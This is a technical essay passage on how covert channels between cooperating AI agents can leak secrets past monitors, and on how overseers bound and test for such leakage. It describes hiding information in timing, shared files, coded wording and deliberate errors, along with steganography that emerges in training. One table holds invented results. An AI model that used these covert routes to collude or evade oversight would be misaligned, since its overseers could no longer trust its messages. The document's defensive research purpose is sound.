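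Some bypasses are too rare for this approach. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that for any limit on the number of trials, harm can be rare enough that seeing none is uninformative, however varied the prompts are. If a bypass works once in 10,000 cases, a tester who runs 300 trials has a 97% chance of never seeing it work. The rate also depends on what counts as an event. If the tester counts only exact copies of the secret string, the tester will miss a receiver that uses half of it.

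## Bounding what could leak, and what a small bound is worth

A test measures what leaked from the agents that took part, on the cases the tester chose. It doesn't limit what another sender could leak, or what the same sender could if it behaved differently later. Such a limit has to come from the design. If a program delivers only messages from a list of four, each message carries at most 2 bits, whatever the sender does. A tester may measure only 0.1 bits from today's sender, but a different sender could leak all 2 bits.

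### Confinement

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program could encode some of the data in the amount. Lampson sorted such leaks by the kind of channel they use:

- Storage, such as a file that the program writes and the owner later reads.
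- Legitimate channels, such as the bill.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

Computer load is a noisy signal, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can send information reliably through any nonzero effect on it. A file's open or closed state can also serve as storage. If the system blocks writes to a file that another program has open, the confined program can signal by opening and closing a file while the owner keeps trying to write to it.

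In a pair of agents, the message corresponds to the bill, a shared folder to storage, and timing to a covert channel. Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels is masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. For example, the customer works out the bill from published prices, and the owner can only accept or reject it. Delivering every message after a fixed delay masks timing in the same way. But an overseer can't mask the message without writing it, which would leave the sender with nothing to do.

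Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested a less demanding alternative, which is to limit how much the covert channels can carry. Restricting the form of the bill can similarly limit what it leaks to a few bits or tens of bits.

### Noninterference

In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference, a formal condition for the absence of any leak. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* explain it with two groups of users who give commands to a computer. The first group doesn't interfere with the second if, for every possible sequence of commands, removing the first group's commands wouldn't change the outputs the second group sees. According to SRI, whose researchers developed the theory, it has provided a formal basis for military systems that handle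 several levels of classified data.

Strict noninterference is too strong for agents that are supposed to communicate, because the sender's message should affect the receiver. The useful version holds the message fixed and requires that nothing else the sender sees or does affects the receiver's output. That output is partly random, so the requirement has to apply to the probabilities of outputs rather than to single outputs. The causal test with a fixed message makes the same comparison, but on a sample of cases instead of every possible case. A log of one run can't establish that the requirement holds, because the requirement also covers what the receiver would have done if the sender had seen something else.

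### Leakage as better guessing

Few useful systems satisfy noninterference completely, so researchers developed quantitative information flow, which measures how much leaks. Mutual information is one measure, but it can be misleading when the danger is that someone guesses a secret in one try. Lecture notes from Boston University and École Polytechnique describe an alternative based on vulnerability, the chance that the best single guess is right. For a secret X and an observation Y, the vulnerability before and after the observation is

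V(X) = max p(x)

V(X | Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x | y)

Each maximum is over the possible secrets x. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

leakage = log₂ [ V(X | Y) / V(X) ]

In the coloured-box example, a message that names the colour raises the probability that the best guess is correct from 25% to 50%, so the leakage is 1 bit, the same as the mutual information.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit key. One faulty program reveals the whole key in an eighth of runs and nothing in the rest, while another reveals the same 8 bits of the key in every run.

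| | Whole key, one run in eight | Eight bits, every run |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key | 12.5% | About 1 in 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 8 bits |

Smith (2011) surveys this theory, including how leakage behaves when the output of one channel feeds into another.

Min-entropy leakage can still understate a rare but serious leak. In the earlier example of a deletion request in one private context out of 1,000, anyone who always guesses "no request" is right 99.9% of the time. A complete leak raises this to 100%, an increase that counts as only 0.0014 bits of leakage. Gain functions address this by giving each guess a value. If spotting a request is worth 1,000 and correctly guessing "no request" is worth 1, a complete leak raises the best expected gain from 1 to 1.999, which counts as almost 1 bit. But the analyst has to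 know in advance which guesses would be valuable.

### What an observer can't learn from messages

All of these calculations require knowing how often each secret occurs together with each observation. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can establish without that information. In their motivating example, a personal assistant reads private records on a user's device and delegates a task to an agent in the cloud. The observer sees every message and action and knows exactly how common each message and each kind of private context is, but doesn't know which private context lay behind each message.

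Suppose the private context is a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the sender writes "a" in two thirds of its messages and "b" in the rest. If the sender ignores the bit, it leaks nothing, but if it always writes "a" when the bit is 0 and writes "a" a third of the time when the bit is 1, it leaks 0.459 bits. The observer can't tell these two cases apart because "a" appears in two thirds of the messages in both.

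Pandey and colleagues prove that the observer can narrow the leakage only to an interval from zero to the largest value the known frequencies allow. The interval shrinks to a single value only if the private context or the message never varies. Watching the receiver doesn't help, because a receiver that acts only on the message treats the same message the same way whoever wrote it.

The problem remains even if the observer knows what the message was supposed to say. In another example, a sender reads a record of a computer fault and tells the receiver which of 16 teams should handle it. The record also contains a private bit unrelated to this choice. Each message names the correct team and ends with a 0 or a 1. An honest sender tosses a coin to choose the digit, while a leaking sender copies the private bit.

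| | Honest sender | Leaking sender |
|---|---|---|
| Faults sent to the correct team | 100% | 100% |
| Messages ending in 1, for every team | 50% | 50% |
| Information about the whole record | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information about the private bit, once the team is known | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Even an observer who knows the correct team for every fault would see no difference. The interval for the private bit is 0 to 1 bit. The interval for the whole record is 4 to 5 bits, because naming one of 16 equally likely teams takes 4 bits.

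The observer could tell the senders apart by learning the true private bit behind some of the messages. With one message, the best guess about which sender wrote it is right 75% of the time, because a digit that doesn't match the bit must have been a coin toss. With ten, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

This result concerns monitoring after the tests, when the private contexts are real medical records or emails that an overseer may not be allowed to see. It doesn't undermine the tests themselves, because a tester who draws fresh secrets already knows which secret lay behind each message. Even a complete record of private contexts and messages isn't enough if the sender and receiver share random bits that the overseer lacks. As with the earlier shared random bit, the message alone then reveals nothing, but the receiver can decode it.

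In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, a program recovered a private bit from all 8,192 test messages. The receiver still chose the correct team for 98.60% of faults, compared with 98.90% when the sender was honest.

### Reducing each message to a fixed form

Pandey and colleagues also show how to impose a limit that doesn't depend on catching the sender. In their experiment, each message had a line naming the faulty part of the system, a line for the severity and a short summary. The receiver was a simple program that read only the first two lines. The researchers put another program in between, which did the following:

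1. Read the part and the severity from the message in the same way as the receiver.
2. Discard the message.
3. Deliver a fixed string for that combination, or the word "REJECT" if the message was invalid.

Every decision stayed the same because the receiver read the same part and severity from the fixed string as from the original message, even though the string left out the original wording, the summary and everything else.

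There are 17 possible strings, so a message can carry at most 4.09 bits. The limit on the private bit is far lower. If the sender names the correct team, the string is the same whether the private bit is 0 or 1. The sender can therefore reveal the bit only by naming a wrong team. Let ε be the share of faults that go to a wrong team or are rejected. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every team, then

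P(right guess about the bit) ≤ 50% + ε

information about the bit ≤ 2ε bits

The factor of 2 is easiest to see with a sender that names the correct team when the bit is 0 and a wrong team when it is 1. It makes a mistake half the time and always reveals the whole bit, so it averages half a mistake per bit revealed.

In the test, 115 of 8,192 faults went wrong, an error rate of 1.40%, so the limit was 0.028 bits per message. Allowing for chance in the measured error rate raises the limit to 0.033 bits at 95% confidence. The program that had recovered the bit from every message was right only 49.95% of the time once the messages were in fixed form.

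Unlike a test result, the formula holds for any sender, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver. The sender can leak more only by making more mistakes, which an overseer who knows the correct answers can count.

The limit holds only if the program in the middle is trustworthy, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing or shared files. It also covers only what the message reveals beyond the correct team. If storage faults come mostly from one office, naming the storage team already reveals something about the office. Most importantly, the method works only for tasks whose messages can be reduced to a short list. Pandey and colleagues state that it doesn't apply to receivers that need free text, and an agent that reads a contract summary is one of these. A designer could still put the payment amount and due date in fixed fields, but any explanation sent with them could carry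 more information.

### From accuracy to bits

For systems without such a limit, a tester can convert a measured score into bits. Suppose a secret has n equally likely values, the receiver names the right one with probability q, and its errors are spread evenly over the other values. The information in its answer is

I = log₂ n + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ [ (1 − q) / (n − 1) ]

With four values and 28% correct, this is 2 − 1.9966, or about 0.0034 bits. A score of 28% is at the edge of the three-point margin in the earlier equivalence tests, so a leak of almost this size could be classed as negligible under those tests. Over 10,000 rounds, a leak of 0.0034 bits per round could add up to about 34 bits. Near chance, the number of bits grows with the square of the excess over chance, so a score of 26% would give only about 4 bits over the same number of rounds.

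What the total means depends on what the agents communicate about:

- If every round has a new, unrelated secret, the 34 bits are spread over 10,000 secrets, and anyone guessing one of them is still right only 28% of the time.
- If the secret stays the same, the total can't exceed its 2 bits. But in 10,000 independent answers, the right value would appear about 2,800 times and each wrong one about 2,400 times, so anyone who counted the answers would almost certainly identify the secret.
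- If the sender can choose what to encode, 34 bits are slightly more than it takes to specify a ten-digit number. A number that has to arrive reliably would need to be shorter, because part of the capacity goes into correcting errors.

The receiver may also have more information than its answers show. A bypass that delivers the secret in 4% of runs, with guesses in the rest, produces the same 28%. If the receiver can distinguish a delivered secret from a guess, it gets 0.08 bits per round, or 800 bits over 10,000 rounds. A score of 28% corresponds to 0.16 bits of min-entropy leakage, because the probability that the best guess is correct rises by a factor of 1.12. A limit stated in bits is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

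Adding up the leakage from each round can also underestimate the total if the agents remember earlier rounds. Two actions that each carry 0 bits about a secret can together reveal it, as the message and the shared random bit did in the earlier example. Pandey and colleagues therefore apply their analysis to the whole series of messages when there are several rounds.

The fixed-form limit grows with the number of messages too. The chance of at least one mistake in T messages is at most T times the error rate ε, so the limit becomes 2Tε. At an error rate of 1.40%, it reaches one bit after 36 messages. An attribute that stays the same for months, such as a diagnosis, may therefore need a much lower error rate than one that changes with every record.

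### Why a small leak may not mean small harm

An overseer who has limited a leak to a few bits will probably want to conclude that it can do little damage. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this doesn't follow when agents can choose what to leak. His note contains no experiments, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Some capacity to leak remains, because removing all of it would usually make the system useless.
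2. The sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what a signal will lead the other to do.
3. They have shared knowledge and habits, which make some choices obvious to both without discussion.
4. The confidential data contains a fact that is short to state but very harmful to reveal, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis.
5. This fact is an obvious choice to both agents, so the sender doesn't have to say which question it is answering. The channel has to carry only the answer.

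Leaking a single bit may cause nearly as much harm as leaking the complete record. Suppose a medical record contains 10,000 bits and an overseer has limited the leak to 1 bit per patient. The receiver learns a ten-thousandth of the record, but if that bit indicates whether the patient has a particular diagnosis, an insurer can use it to refuse coverage.

Schroeder de Witt partly accepts the objection that this is only compression, with shared habits serving as a codebook the agents already have. The classical theory always allowed for clever codes, so its limits on bits are still correct. But he argues that the agents choose what to keep when they compress the data, and they can choose according to the damage it will do. He also acknowledges that quantitative information flow already distinguishes leakage from harm. However, the analyst supplies its gain functions, and agents might pick a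 fact whose value the analyst hadn't considered.

The fifth premise has the least evidence. The tacit coordination experiments showed that models often settle on the same option without communicating, but an obvious option isn't necessarily a harmful one. To settle on the most damaging fact in a record, two agents would have to agree on what counts as damaging and have some reason to reveal it. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that confinement can still work if the agents' goals keep them from harming the customer. His argument therefore shows that a limit on bits isn't enough by itself, but not that agents would use a small leak in this way.

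Limiting the number of possible messages still limits harm to some extent. Suppose the receiver responds to each of N possible messages in the most harmful way it can, and no response does negative harm. Without a message, it could pick one of those N responses at random and do, on average, at least 1/N as much harm. A message with two possible values can therefore at most double the expected harm the receiver could do without it. For example, if the receiver has to guess a long password to do harm, doubling its tiny chance of guessing correctly hardly matters.

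This limit covers what the receiver could do, which may be more than it would do. Without knowing who has the diagnosis, an agent that handles insurance applications could harm every patient who has it by refusing all applicants, but someone would notice. One bit per applicant lets it refuse only those with the diagnosis. The argument is strongest for harms like this, where the receiver has to be selective to avoid getting caught.

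### When a limit on leakage also limits harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions and says that at least one must hold before a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm:

1. The sender isn't strategic.
2. The agents lack the shared knowledge or habits that would make a harmful fact an obvious choice for both.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

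An ordinary program with a complete specification can meet the condition of not being strategic, because nothing in it favors a diagnosis over any other part of a record. A language model has no such specification, and one that leaks nothing harmful in tests may behave differently elsewhere. A sender can also leak without any strategy. In the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the honest sender had instructions not to mention or hint at certain administrative details, yet 18.8% of its messages stated at least one of them. A careless sender may reveal the most harmful fact without aiming to, so this condition makes the worst case less likely but doesn't rule it out.

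Language models learn from much of the same text, so their shared knowledge and habits are hard to remove. Choosing the sender and receiver from different model families helps less than one might hope, since isolated models from different families could often signal to each other when told to. Removing shared files and histories takes away other things they could coordinate on, but both models would still know that certain diagnoses are sensitive. A tester would have to show that the two agents don't settle on the same harmful fact, for every kind of record they might handle, and no existing test comes close.

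The capacity condition is the only one an overseer can check with numbers, but it is too weak as stated. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. A channel that carries half a bit meets the condition but can still let the receiver answer correctly 89% of the time. At 0.0034 bits, the best possible accuracy is about 53%, which is much safer for a single message. Schroeder de Witt comes closer to the right standard elsewhere in the note, where he says the channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact.

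The capacity also has to include every message sent while the fact stays the same. At 0.0034 bits per round, the total reaches 1 bit after about 300 rounds.

Rare facts are even harder to protect. A diagnosis that one patient in 1,000 has carries only 0.011 bits of entropy, so a limit of 0.028 bits per message doesn't meet the condition. Even with messages in a fixed form, a sender could in principle reveal the diagnosis by naming one particular wrong team for exactly the patients who have it. This would raise the sender's error rate by 0.1 percentage points, and an overseer who looks only at the overall rate would probably attribute the increase to ordinary mistakes.

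The condition on capacity is much easier to meet when the harm depends on a large amount of data. Copying a customer database of a million bits at 0.0034 bits per round would take about 300 million rounds. A limit on bits therefore protects well against bulk theft, but a single sensitive fact needs other protection as well.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit harm directly, whatever the agents communicate. In the insurance example, the receiver could be allowed to approve applications but not to refuse them, with a person deciding the rest. That person would need to judge each application without knowing that the agent had not approved it, because the agent's choice of cases could otherwise pass on the diagnosis.

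## Stress tests with agents trained to get round the message

An agent that summarises a contract has no reason to put the payment amount anywhere except in its summary, so other routes that could carry the amount may go unused in every test of such agents. For example, the receiver might be able to see how many searches the sender has left for the day. If the sender makes the same number of searches whatever the amount, tests with fresh secrets will not reveal this route. The same agents might start using it later, for instance after further training that rewards them for filling in more forms correctly.

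A stress test trains a sender and a receiver with a reward that they can earn reliably only if more information passes between them than the message is supposed to carry. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, so it works as a search for routes for the extra information that nobody has thought of.

### Rewarding the receiver for naming the secret

A simple version goes as follows:

1. In each run, a program draws one of 16 equally likely secrets and shows it only to the sender.
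2. The program delivers the same fixed message every time, so the message can't contain the secret.
3. The receiver names one of the 16 values, and both agents earn a reward if it is right.
4. After many runs, the tester stops the training, freezes both agents' weights and draws new secrets for a held-out test.
5. The tester compares the held-out score with chance, which is 6.25%.

The held-out test is necessary because the rewards reveal the training secrets to the receiver after it has answered.

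If the sender may choose among four messages, the tester has to compare the score with a ceiling of 25% instead of 6.25%. If the sender may write free text, the agents can also succeed by hiding the secret in the wording. The tester can check for this by delivering saved messages instead.

Suppose the receiver correctly names 400 of 1,000 new secrets when given the fixed message. This score is far above chance, so some route exists, even if it hasn't been identified. A score of 40% corresponds to 0.68 bits per run, or 0.60 bits at the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. These figures assume that the receiver's errors are spread evenly over the wrong values, and uneven errors would only raise them. The result is a lower bound on the route's capacity, because better-trained agents might send more information through it.

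A score at chance is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that these agents didn't find a way round the message with this reward and this amount of training.

### When the search finds nothing

Training agents to communicate can fail even when a good route is available. It succeeded in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* and many older studies. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), however, senders had to convey rules to a receiver through a code they developed in training, and some settled on sending the same message whatever the rule. Staged training, or a penalty on uninformative messages, prevented this. The study also cites earlier work in which agents learned more reliably when the receiver's errors could adjust the sender directly through the channel than when both learned only from reward. A tester usually can't make such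 adjustments through a file or a clock, so a stress test has to rely on learning from reward alone, which is less reliable.

The tester can check for this kind of failure by seeing whether the sender's behaviour still depends on the secret. If the sender behaves identically for all 16 values, the receiver has nothing to detect, and more training of the receiver alone won't help.

The number of values the secret can take also affects whether training works. With 16 values, an untrained receiver earns a reward by luck about once in 16 runs, which gives training something to reinforce. A long random string is good for detecting rare leaks, but agents trained with one might never earn a reward.

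A failed search is more convincing after more training and attempts from new starting points. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding a certain route, ten independent attempts will all miss it 11% of the time, and fourteen will all miss it 4% of the time. But attempts that start from the same language model are not fully independent, because they may share a weakness. Trying stronger models reduces this problem, since a route may require planning or memory that a small model lacks.

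To find out how likely the search was to succeed, the tester also needs a positive control, which here is a bypass that the tester plants and the search should find. Makonnen and colleagues did something similar when they tested their measure of leakage in controlled synthetic experiments before applying it to trained models.

### Planted bypasses and the detection limit

By planting smaller and smaller bypasses, the tester can find the point at which the search begins to miss them. Medical laboratories do much the same with blood and sputum tests. They first measure samples that contain none of the substance. *Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays* defines the limit of blank as the highest reading to expect from such samples. The limit of detection is the smallest amount that a test can consistently distinguish from a blank. *Development of a candidate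 reference method for the simultaneous quantification of betaine*, which concerns a blood test, calculates them as

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of low-concentration samples

where SD is the standard deviation. The factor 1.645 means that about 5% of blanks read above the limit of blank, and about 5% of samples at the limit of detection read below it.

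For agents, a blank is a system in which the tester has closed every known route. The tester then plants a bypass that shows the receiver the secret in a known share of runs. With 16 secrets and 1,000 held-out trials, accuracy on blanks averages 6.25% with a standard deviation of 0.77 points, so the limit of blank is 7.5%. The limit of detection is about 9.0% accuracy, which corresponds to a bypass that works in 3% of runs.

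This calculation accounts only for chance variation in the held-out test. It assumes that the agents have learned to use the bypass, which is in doubt. The tester therefore also has to repeat the training from new starting points for every size of bypass. The last column of the table gives invented results for 20 searches at each size.

| Share of runs in which the bypass works | Expected score if the agents use it | Chance that the held-out test detects it | Searches that detect it |
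|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0% | Over 99.9% | 20 of 20 |
| 10% | 15.6% | Over 99.9% | 20 of 20 |
| 5% | 10.9% | Over 99.9% | 12 of 20 |
| 2% | 8.1% | About 75% | 4 of 20 |
| No bypass | 6.25% | About 5% | 1 of 20 |

When the bypass works in 5% of runs, the held-out test would almost never miss a pair that had learned to use it, so the eight failures must have happened because the pairs did not learn it in training. The smallest bypass that every search found works in 10% of runs, so the practical detection limit is about three times the 3% from the formula.

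By the same reasoning as for rare events, 20 successes in 20 searches show with 95% confidence only that a search detects this bypass at least 86% of the time. Raising this lower bound to 95% would take 59 successes in 59 searches.

A detection limit also applies only to bypasses about as easy to learn as the planted one. A file that states the secret is easier to use than a delay of a few seconds, even if both are available equally often. The tester should therefore plant several kinds of bypass in the real system. As a similar check, the betaine study compared detection limits in diluted blood samples and a plain salt solution, in case other substances in the blood affected the result, and found them comparable.

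Varying the conditions also helps. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* reports 120 measurements of blank sputum and 120 of sputum with a known small amount of a bacterial molecule added. The measurements covered several days, two batches of reagents and two machines. A detection limit from a single training setup would leave out this kind of variation.

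### Hidden information without any aim to hide it

Stress tests are designed to find hidden signals, but ordinary training can also produce them. An early example is CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017. One network turned aerial photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded the networks when the maps looked real and the rebuilt photographs matched the originals.

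Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that photographs rebuilt from maps contained details the maps didn't visibly show. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed only solid grey there. Many photographs fit the same map, so the visible map couldn't have determined the dots. The network that made the map had learned to encode such details in variations too faint to see.

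Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to a map changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. The second network had also adapted, since smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph as training went on. Nobody had rewarded the networks for hiding information. They had to produce realistic maps while preserving details that realistic maps don't show, and a faint signal let them do both. In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), filtering such signals out of artificial microscope images improved the results of a model that learned from those images to outline cell nuclei.

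In a more recent example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe in words another model's internal state, which is a list of numbers, and a third to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. The researchers scored each reconstruction on a scale from 0, no better than always guessing the average state, to 1, a perfect match. The reward depended on this match and didn't require the text to be true or readable.

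In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose, so the receiver was getting more from the messages as they became harder for people to read. The researchers then began training both models on ordinary summaries and penalised large changes in the writer's behaviour, and the text stayed readable. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the scores only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The researchers found little evidence of a hidden code in these later runs, but think one would probably appear with enough optimisation.

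A follow-up from summer 2026, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, started training with deliberately false descriptions instead. The system still scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 after the usual start. But a language model that checked the descriptions against the original text rated only 0.7% of their claims plausible, compared with 7.6% after the usual start.

The receiver could therefore reconstruct the state almost as well from text that was nearly all false. A few true details may be enough for this, without a hidden code. Even the false descriptions used in training usually quoted the last word of the original text correctly, and a system whose starting descriptions covered only the end of the text scored 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the original text in a pattern the receiver has learned. In both cases, an overseer who took the text at face value would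 believe mostly false claims.

### Fixed-versus-random tests on chips

Training agents to find a route is expensive, and engineers who test encryption chips have a cheaper way to look for leaks. A chip's power consumption can vary with the data it processes, which may allow an attacker to work out the secret key. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, describe a test, first presented in 2011, that looks for any such variation without trying to recover the key. It works as follows:

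1. The chip encrypts one fixed input thousands of times and random inputs thousands of times. The tester mixes the two kinds of run, so that a gradual change in temperature won't look like a leak.
2. For each moment of the encryption, the tester compares the average power μ in the two groups, using their variances σ² and numbers of runs N:

   t = (μ_fixed − μ_random) / √(σ²_fixed / N_fixed + σ²_random / N_random)

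3. The chip fails if t is above 4.5, or below −4.5, at the same moment in two separate sets of data.

On an unprotected smart card, t reached 74.9, and four minutes of data were enough for the card to fail. Tests of particular intermediate values were less reliable. One group of 128 tests on the same card never exceeded 4.17, so running only those tests would have passed a leaky card. A protected chip passed every test the researchers ran, with a maximum t of 3.94. However, its operating mode didn't allow repeated encryption of the same input with the same key, so they couldn't run the fixed-versus-random test on it.

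Without a leak, t passes the 4.5 threshold in either direction only about seven times in a million, but *Rosita++* (2021) points out that this assumes a single test. With 10,000 independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 7%, which is why the repetition matters. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) reports that the test is still widely used, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) applies it to a chip that runs neural networks.

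A tester can do the same with agents by keeping the message fixed and giving the sender one secret in half of the runs and random secrets in the rest. The tester then compares what the receiver does and everything it could observe, such as file sizes, delays and remaining tool calls. If any average differs between the two sets of runs, there may be a leak, even if the receiver has never used it. The test can't reveal a route that the sender doesn't use, so it doesn't replace training the sender to get round the message.

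The choice of fixed secret also matters, and *Rosita++* warns that a pass applies only to the fixed inputs and number of measurements in the test. Suppose the sender takes ten seconds longer when the secret is 7 than when it is any of the other 15 values. The average difference from random secrets is 9.4 seconds if the fixed secret is 7, but only 0.6 seconds if it is 3. Detecting the smaller difference takes 225 times as many runs.

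*Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) says that a failed side-channel test shows a leak, while a pass shows only that the tester found none with that many measurements. The same asymmetry applies to a search with trained agents. The usual side-channel test, Welch's t-test, compares only averages, so it can miss information in how widely the measurements vary. *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2017) gives an example of a realistic protection scheme that looks very safe by this test but is easy to break.

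An international standard, ISO 17825, nevertheless made these tests the only required check against one major class of power attacks on common kinds of encryption. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, object that the tests can't prove there is no leak. They recommend choosing the number of measurements according to the smallest leak that matters. By their formula, with a threshold of 4.5, a tester needs about 11,400 measurements for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and 1.14 million for a difference of 0.01. A chip that allows 20 measurements a second can provide 1.14 million in 16 hours. An agent that needs a minute per run would take more than two years, unless the tester ran many copies at once.

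### Whether trained agents resemble deployed ones

A fair objection is that agents trained to signal to each other are no longer the agents an overseer wants to learn about. Their signals may also be useless to anyone else. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, a message from the receiver's training partner raised the receiver's probability of the correct answer from 0.334 to 0.803. Across 90 combinations of agents from separate training runs, the average gain was 0.001, and in 51 of them the message made the receiver's answer worse.

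The objection is weaker when the route is part of the system. If a trained receiver finds the secret in a shared folder, the deployed receiver can open that folder too, and the designer can close the route without knowing whether the deployed agents would have used it. But a code in the wording of messages works only if both agents know it, so finding one shows what the message channel can carry, not that the deployed agents use it. The tester can check whether the deployed sender's wording varies with the secret. Agents that later train together on a shared task may also develop a code, as the CycleGAN networks did without any reward for secrecy.

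The difference between trained and deployed agents is a bigger problem when the search finds no route round the message. Researchers often train small models because it costs less, and a small model may miss a route that a larger one could use. Training can also damage abilities that the agent needs to find a route. A failed search is therefore more informative if the tester starts from copies of the deployed models and repeats the search when the models or their tools change.
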